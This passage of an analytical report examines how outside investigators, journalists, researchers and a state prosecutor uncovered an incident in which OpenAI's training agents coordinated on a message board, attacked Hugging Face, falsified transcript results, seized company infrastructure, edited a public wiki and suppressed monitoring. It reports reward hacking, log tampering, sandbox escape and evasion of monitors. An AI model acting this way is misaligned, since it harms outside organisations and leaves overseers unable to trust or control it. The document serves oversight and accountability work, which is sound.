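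During their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators found a way to measure how much was missing. An agent had written each message on the board, so if they had that agent's transcript, it should show the agent writing the message. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out the file fragments, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. The search succeeded for only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face.

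OpenAI checked this result. A more detailed search traced six of the fifteen to their authors. The company then drew 2,000 messages at random, picked out about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for authors that the search had overlooked, the 285 or so transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The larger sample was useful because three out of fifteen is statistically compatible with anything from about 4% to 48%. But even the small sample showed that the investigators were probably missing most of the attack.

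OpenAI had found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the weaknesses that the agents exploited. Such a search can easily miss agents that planned the work or built tools for others. There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding the rest. The 285 were about 22% of the transcripts that the investigators eventually read and held about 30% of the activity, so the search did only slightly better than picking transcripts at random.

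The message board revealed the gap because it was a second record of the same events, and it listed agents whether or not anyone at OpenAI had thought to search for them. OpenAI had also supplied the board, so it was not fully independent evidence. But to conceal an agent, the company would have had to remove the agent's transcript, its messages and other agents' replies to it.

On 12 August OpenAI sent the investigators its results and invited them to examine a fuller set of transcripts. This time it had searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely source of six more. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's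 relevant activity. Some transcripts broke off early or had pieces missing, so the investigators estimated that they could read only a little over 90% of the activity.

This check could not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package server. The investigators found nothing that contradicted this estimate, but they did not examine it carefully.

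### What changed with each visit

After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues better understood how the agents reasoned about ethical limits and had sorted the messages into basic types. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They had also mistaken PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, they discovered that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. They could now match almost any message to its author and work out which agent had organised what.

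On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had altered some of the transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first offered, they would have published their report without knowing this. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

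OpenAI deserves credit for testing a criticism of its own data and then supplying most of what was missing. But it made that decision alone, and it had decided the opposite nine days earlier. The investigators had little leverage beyond their freedom to describe the gaps. That may have been enough, because a report is unlikely to reassure readers if it states that it covers less than a third of the evidence.

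At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The attack therefore seems to have lost much of its force before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues thought that some outside process had probably ended the runs, but they did not know what it was, and OpenAI's staff were best placed to find out.

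### Analysing the attack with a model that took part

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public and which the investigators used for most of their reading.

OpenAI let the investigators use Sol for free and without the filters that normally restrict its work on hacking, and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. Sol read every part of the transcripts, listed the relevant passages, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote well over a thousand pages of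 conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents' messages were so cryptic that a passage often made no sense without a lot of context.

Wijk and colleagues caught several mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered records. Wijk and colleagues expected that they had missed other errors.

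Sol's bias in favour of the agents was harder to correct for than simple mistakes. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as temporary diagnostics. Sol's summary did not make clear that this description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, its review suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told The New York Times that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous".

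This makes some of the findings more reliable than others. Counting the agents that used the board required little judgement about their motives, so the figure of 1,200 is probably sound. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer, is the most exposed to Sol's weaknesses, because it depends on a credulous reader having found few such attempts. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that the company's own monitoring had found no severe deception so far, but that evidence also comes from OpenAI. The finding may well be right, but Wijk and colleagues cautioned that their searches could not rule out much clearer cases, especially if there were only a few.

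Lack of time made the investigators more dependent on Sol. The team stayed at OpenAI's offices until ten each night but still didn't have time to read or use much of the analysis from three of the twelve full searches. For one of these, a search for agents evading security checks, the report relies mostly on an earlier version run on the incomplete set of transcripts.

Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process more than a thousand raw chains of thought, when it was willing to publish only thirty excerpts. The investigators could not have read everything by hand in six days. Wijk and colleagues believed that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, which suggests that a longer investigation with a larger team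 could have relied less on Sol.

### Records that the agents had altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents deliberately inserted false results to try to fool a scorer they imagined would read the transcript. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to recognise. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some known examples. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had falsified their records on a large scale or rewritten earlier parts of a transcript, but they could not rule out either possibility.

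The agents under investigation had tampered with the logs. People who worry about the reliability of a developer's logs are usually worried about the developer's honesty, but neither an honest developer nor a subpoena could have prevented this tampering.

The limits on the investigation weakened the evidence even on the subjects it covered. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it and could probably have deleted or edited messages. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have affected their data much, but they had no transcripts from those days to check, because OpenAI had set 13 July as the end of the period they could investigate.

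OpenAI described the tampering differently, writing in its own report that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This may be compatible with the investigators' findings. OpenAI may have meant that no agent rewrote a stored log, while the investigators were describing logs that accurately recorded a false result. Or OpenAI's monitors may use different records from the ones the investigators received. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably conclude that the logs were sound. The investigators did not see the report before OpenAI published it, so they had no chance to ask what the sentence meant.

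### Adverse findings and excluded questions

Despite these restrictions, the investigators published several findings against OpenAI's interest. The table sets each one beside related questions that they could not pursue.

| Published finding | Questions outside the scope |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate were in contact, and about 700 attacked another company | Should OpenAI's safeguards have stopped them? |
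| Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, and no agent was found to have alerted a human | How did training produce this behaviour? Would the agents have done anything worse? |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, took part | Would its usual filters have prevented the attack? |
| The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release | Could it have influenced released models, for example by generating their training data? |
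| Agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts | What did agents do to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July? |
| An agent gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July | Did OpenAI respond properly to the earlier warnings? |

The most damaging evidence about the agents came from their raw chains of thought, which OpenAI did not have to share. These showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task and sometimes had ethical doubts, but rarely stopped. One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Without the chains of thought, an investigator could have seen what the agents did but would have struggled to show that they knew it was wrong.

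The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions, and classed this as reward hacking, a long-standing problem in which a model earns a good score in a way its trainers did not intend. METR and Redwood replied that the agents had "already figured out how to generate the answer", as quoted in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators said the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

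The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Wijk and colleagues also found agents looking for solutions to particular tasks. But their account is more worrying than OpenAI's because the agents went beyond stealing answers, a familiar kind of cheating, and organised a research effort to mislead the system they thought was checking them. The investigators depended on OpenAI's records, model and offices, but they did not repeat the company's explanation.

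### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI answered many of the excluded questions in its own report, and some of the answers were more damaging than anything the outsiders published. On 12 May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on the package server. By 26 May they were using it to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They made some fixes and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance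 of the messages, and conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI reported that during training it had rewarded agents for some of the habits they later showed in the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it exactly, and received a reward. In later reviews, OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

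According to the report, agents also gained control of a group of OpenAI's own cloud machines on 19 July and created connections that potentially exposed a limited part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. A different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left behind.

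A company has little reason to invent facts like these, so they are probably true, though outsiders cannot tell what else OpenAI knew and left out. Its reassurances warrant more caution. OpenAI stated that the incident did not affect customer data, and that its automatic reviewing system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. It also found that the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses in its products. The last two claims come from experiments that OpenAI devised after the attack and described as preliminary. METR and Redwood had no authority to check any of the three.

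OpenAI called the attack the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". This could have hurt the company, because it was an embarrassing admission about control, or helped it, because it was also an impressive claim about what its models can do.

OpenAI also wrote that it had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings". In another passage, it listed CrowdStrike among experts "retained to assist counsel". It did not say which findings CrowdStrike had checked or whether the firm disagreed with any, so readers of its report have to rely on OpenAI's account of what was validated. CrowdStrike has more experience than METR of tracing intrusions through computer networks, and it may well have seen more of OpenAI's systems, but it was working for the company and its lawyers. Companies often hire security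 firms through their lawyers, partly because this can help to keep the firm's work confidential in a lawsuit.

Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face published a month earlier, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. She noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and did not respond to her question about them. The outside investigators described those instructions only in general terms. As a result, the public has a detailed independent account of about one week of the two months and only OpenAI's less detailed account of the rest.

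### How much the relationship affected the report

Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that concern about future invitations had influenced some of their judgement calls, explaining that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They also wanted to avoid punishing developers for sharing information voluntarily. That reason is more public-spirited than wanting to be invited back, but it also encourages restraint.

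The admission doesn't contradict the investigators' insistence that their conclusions stand, because a report can be softened without containing a false conclusion. OpenAI commented on the drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. Its comments covered redactions and also led the investigators to make corrections and change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes were probably improvements, because OpenAI's staff understood their systems better than three visiting investigators could. But an investigator afraid of losing access would be most likely to give way on emphasis and tone. Outsiders can't tell how much of the editing was improvement and how much was concession without comparing the drafts.

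The published text gives some reason to think any softening was limited. The investigators wrote that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, which was awkward for OpenAI, their host, because it was selling the model. They also contradicted OpenAI on the agents' motive and listed the excluded subjects clearly enough for critics to find them easily.

Wijk and colleagues also thank OpenAI throughout the report and call its cooperation "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry", and that the company had invited the researchers in, supported publication, and would use what it learned to support future investigations better. OpenAI has a fair point. It could have kept outsiders away and published only its own report, and the altered transcripts might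 then never have come to light. But a precedent also establishes what other developers can offer and still call an investigation independent. If they follow this one exactly, they will choose the dates and exclude their own conduct from the questions investigated.

### The critics

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, so he had reason to defend the report. He nevertheless told The New York Times that the investigation covered only "a small part of the things that went on here", and arguably not the most important. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more useful for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI wrote that this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. Even if that is correct, the agents' ability to take over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure still matters,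 because a developer has to use its own infrastructure to contain its agents.

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objected to the restrictions on access. She argued that assessors should be able to examine AI systems because they can already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property. Her comparison supports letting investigators see more than they are allowed to publish, as OpenAI did with the chains of thought. Trade secrets were also only a small part of the problem. Protecting them might justify removing details of how OpenAI trained a model, but it hardly explains why the investigators could not ask whether staff had responded properly to an alarm on 27 June.

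Other critics blamed the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, complained that a corner shop faces safety rules when it sells a hot sandwich, whereas OpenAI could run thousands of agents with no oversight or licence. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The New York Times that he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because developers report such incidents voluntarily. He wanted reporting to be mandatory, which would help investigators learn that an incident had happened. But it would not have given Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt the missing transcripts any sooner or let them ask more than seven questions.

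## Evidence obtained without the developer's control

OpenAI decided which transcripts METR and Redwood could read, but it did not hold every record of what its agents had done. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack. Strangers found traces of other agents on public websites, a British government institute ran tests and kept the logs, and California's attorney general demanded documents. These sources revealed incidents that OpenAI had not announced. They were much less useful for explaining why the agents had acted as they did, and most still depended on something from OpenAI.

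### Hugging Face's records

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack on 27 July 2026, a month before the reports from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted it with the little that OpenAI had released by then. According to the timeline, as quoted on a links page by the blogger skybrian, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The attacker was inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half of those four and a half days.

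These records were good evidence of how the attack worked. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists two ways in, along with a shared credential that gave unrestricted control over groups of servers and a channel for sending instructions that ran entirely on public web services. A victim has reason to exaggerate an attacker's skill, because that makes the break-in look more forgivable. But admitting to such a powerful shared credential is embarrassing, which makes the report more believable.

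Hugging Face could not tell from its records whose agents these were. The software developer Simon Willison describes how it and OpenAI worked this out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again and asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Without that second contact, Hugging Face might not have learned whose agents had attacked it until much later.

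The timeline also gave only weak evidence of the agent's motive. Hugging Face wrote in the timeline's summary that, "as far as we were able to infer", the agent was trying to cheat and expected to find the test's solutions at Hugging Face (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood, who could read the chains of thought, later disagreed about the main motive. Hugging Face's explanation was close to OpenAI's but doesn't independently confirm it, because Hugging Face probably learned at least some of what it knew about the test from OpenAI.

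Hugging Face also described the attacker as a single autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models, whereas METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents. Hundreds of agents that share credentials and tools can look like one intruder to the victim, so a victim can write a very good report and still miss the coordination among them, which was arguably the most alarming part of the incident.

Hugging Face reconstructed what the agent did from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation. Agents at OpenAI have falsified parts of their transcripts, so investigators should check such logs against the state of the victim's servers where possible.

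A victim can report only an attack that it notices. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites without permission, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. If an agent removes the evidence from the victim's logs, the developer's transcript may be the only record left, and the victim may learn of the attack only if the developer tells it. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the organisations affected, but an organisation that has heard nothing still can't tell whether its systems are safe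 or OpenAI's search missed them.

### The German wiki

Some agents left traces in public. In late August 2026 a group of researchers searched the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. The researchers told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that visitors can edit.

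Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had chosen themselves. They shared test answers and ways around their internet restrictions, and discussed how to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. The number of names is a poor guide to the number of agents, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

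The researchers did not need anyone's permission to read any of this. METR and Redwood would have had little chance of finding it at OpenAI, because OpenAI had only allowed them to investigate a later period. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* dates the activity to the month before that period began.

It was harder to show that the agents belonged to OpenAI. According to Outlook Business, the researchers relied on three clues. About half of the usernames, such as "OAIResearchMar26", seemed to refer to OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the wiki after the activity.

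The employees' visits are the strongest clue that the agents were OpenAI's, since few people at OpenAI would otherwise have had a reason to look at an obscure German wiki. Some invented figures show how much depends on the visits. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a one in five chance that the agents were OpenAI's, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader judges the usernames three times as likely if the agents were OpenAI's as if they weren't, the Azure traffic twice as likely, and the visits ten times as likely. If the clues are independent, the reader can multiply the odds by 60, which gives 15 to 1, or about 94%. But a hoaxer could have invented the names and rented space on Azure. If the reader ignores both of those clues, the odds are 2.5 to 1, or about 71%.

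A hoax is still hard to believe, because someone would have had to fake thousands of technical conversations and then wait for months without drawing attention to them.

OpenAI's response made a hoax less likely still. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents, and that the activity in Germany would not have belonged in a report on the Hugging Face incident because it was unrelated. This explanation makes little sense unless OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own, though it doesn't confirm the researchers' counts or their reading of the messages. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks, so the outsiders seem to have discovered something the company already knew.

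Nobody could tell from the public messages how the agents had ended up on this particular wiki. Willison suggested that if agents that used the wiki did better on their tasks, training might have built knowledge of the site into the model, so that later agents knew where to go from the start. He wanted OpenAI to say whether this had happened, because only its training records could settle the question. He also had a theory about how agents that were not supposed to post anything had managed to edit a website. Their sandbox seemed to allow requests that fetch a page, on the assumption that such requests change nothing, but the wiki's software, which was more than twenty years old, apparently accepted edits sent in them.

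A few days after the Reuters story, Fortune (2026) reported that escaped OpenAI agents had reached twelve websites besides the wiki, and commented that outside researchers, not the companies, were uncovering the scale of the problem. In September, OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents involving its models, which CBS News described in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

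Searches like this one tend to find agents that write on public pages, in large numbers, under names that identify them. An agent that quietly copied a private database would leave nothing for an outsider to find. The method could also become less useful as developers learn to block the routes that outsiders have publicised, or if agents stop naming their employer. Still, it takes few resources and needs the developer's cooperation only when somebody asks who owns the agents.

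### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

An investigator can also create its own records by running the agents itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 test runs. The Institute held the logs, so no developer could choose which ones it read.

The Institute also knew how many runs there had been, so a rate of bad behaviour can be calculated from its logs, and a second team can check that rate by reading the same 122 transcripts. Hugging Face and the researchers who found the wiki could not say how many OpenAI agents had behaved well over the same period, so their evidence cannot show how common the bad behaviour was.

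However, 122 runs are too few to rule out rare behaviour. If agents never did something in 122 independent runs, they might still do it in up to 2.4% of runs, at 95% confidence. That would be nearly 500 of the twenty thousand agents in the payroll example. A test of this size is also unlikely to reproduce cooperation on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

Developers had to supply the models and switch off their safeguards before the Institute could run these tests. They could therefore choose which systems the Institute tested, though they could not edit its evidence afterwards. A testing institute might never have received the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

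With the safeguards switched off, the results may overstate the danger from products the public can buy. They could more accurately reflect the danger from developers' own experiments, because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes such protections while training and testing models.

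### The three dismissed researchers

Employees can tell an investigator things that logs don't record, such as who saw an alarm and why nobody acted on it. At the start of October 2026, about five weeks after METR and Redwood published their report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the investigation.

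The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their chats on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

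OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his complaint that he received no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

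According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations, and that it was finalising contracts with more of them.

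Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to decide between these accounts. The company may have had a good case, since a leaked model design could be worth a great deal to a competitor. The Wall Street Journal's first report did not connect the dismissals with the Hugging Face investigation, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* points out. The three researchers' public statements were mostly about monitoring future models and added little to what was known about the attack.

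The dismissals could still make future witnesses less willing to talk, even if OpenAI was right. Its employees know that it dismissed a colleague whose job was to speak to METR, and that he says he was dismissed over how he did it. They don't know what he did wrong, so the safest response is to say less than the rules allow. Wang wrote that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by explaining what the three had shared, but it said it generally keeps employment matters private.

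If employees become even modestly less willing to talk, an investigator could become much less likely to learn what happened. Suppose four employees know that a team ignored an alarm, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it. If they decide independently, the investigator has a 76% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each employee's chance to 10%, that falls to 34%. In practice, colleagues talk to each other and may all stay silent together, which would lower it further.

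There is little direct evidence yet that staff have become less willing to talk. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented, while most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Fear could explain this silence, but people also tend to keep quiet about a colleague's dismissal when they don't know the facts.

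The phone inspections may matter as much as the dismissals. An employee who wants to tell an investigator something in confidence now has to consider that the company may ask to see their personal phone, and that using disappearing messages may look suspicious. Disappearing messages also leave the investigator with no record to support the employee's account if the company denies it.

### California's complaint

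California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand answers from OpenAI without relying on its voluntary cooperation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

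California's complaint says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the admitted total is also higher than what outside researchers had found.

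Most of the complaint consists of allegations. The state says that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards, and put growth before safety. It makes these claims "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for allegations that a plaintiff doesn't know firsthand to be true, and no court has ruled on any of them. The figure of 80 is stronger evidence because the state attributes it to OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate to a prosecutor. In its published replies to the lawsuit, OpenAI objects to being singled out and does not address the count.

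But the number comes from the developer, so it depends on OpenAI's own searches and its definition of losing control. An agent that attacks a hospital and one that sends a single forbidden web request might each count as one incident. Rijo points out that the state's press release calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", whereas the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. IBTimes UK also warns that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. In this case the investigator exaggerated, and it had an incentive to do so because it is suing.

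Little else of substance seems to have come from the subpoenas. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had supplied only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is one side's description of the documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to, and Bonta sued only about seven weeks after the announced subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could run into the same difficulty.

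A detailed list would be far more useful than a total because outsiders could test whether it was complete. Suppose researchers had independently found 15 incidents involving OpenAI's agents. If 12 of them were on the company's list of 80, that would suggest the list covered about four fifths of all incidents, for a total of around 100. If only five were on it, that would suggest the list covered a third, for a total of around 240. Both estimates would probably be too low, because developers are most likely to notice the same incidents that outsiders can find. Without the list, outsiders can't do this calculation, and the 80 is best treated as a minimum under OpenAI's definition.

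The state also built much of its case from OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions one example, OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Material taken from OpenAI's publications isn't independent evidence, and using it in a lawsuit may lead other developers to publish less. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both reported their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. A developer that looks for incidents and reports them will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. OpenAI's position would be stronger, though, if it had published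 the other 50 or so incidents before a prosecutor asked about them.

The lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to hand over the list and the transcripts behind it, much as the subpostmasters' lawsuit led to the disclosure of Fujitsu's Known Error Log.

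## The terms on which outside assessors work inside developers

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. They will test its models and safeguards rather than investigate incidents, but the same few organisations do both kinds of work. METR examined the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is one of the four, has its own programme of incident investigations. The assessors' terms show what a developer will currently grant to outsiders it has chosen, and which powers it insists on keeping.

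### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

In a second project at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. A Reuters story carried by CNA says the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

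The researchers found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. This finding concerns the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, a subject the Hugging Face agreement had put out of scope. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Some secrecy is reasonable while a weakness is unpatched, but OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. OpenAI has less reason to keep the details private if the patches work, and its statement is false reassurance if they don't.

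OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had no right to disclose any redactions independently. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed a few technical details or most of what mattered. In the Hugging Face investigation, which overlapped with this review, METR and Redwood had the right to disclose redactions. The terms therefore seem to depend on each negotiation rather than on either side's settled policy. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

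### METR at Anthropic

METR had earlier placed a researcher at Anthropic to attack the company's monitoring of its internal agents. According to 4o4-ai's summary of METR's post, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version. Colleagues who would normally check the researcher's reasoning could not read all of it. METR wrote that some of the weaknesses had since been patched. It also wrote that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, but the public has to take that conclusion largely on trust.

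METR then carried out a much larger assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also saw benchmark results for unreleased models and informal polls of staff on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of help from AI.

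It's hard to say whether this finding was adverse to Anthropic. A doubling of speed was embarrassing because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in September. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well like a developer that was speeding up.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information. According to METR's statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence in a table and marked which items it could discuss. It conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement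 far more than was ideal, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and an investigator with complete editorial freedom might have withheld some of the same material. But Anthropic made the decision and also stood to gain commercially from it.

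### The four agreements of November 2026

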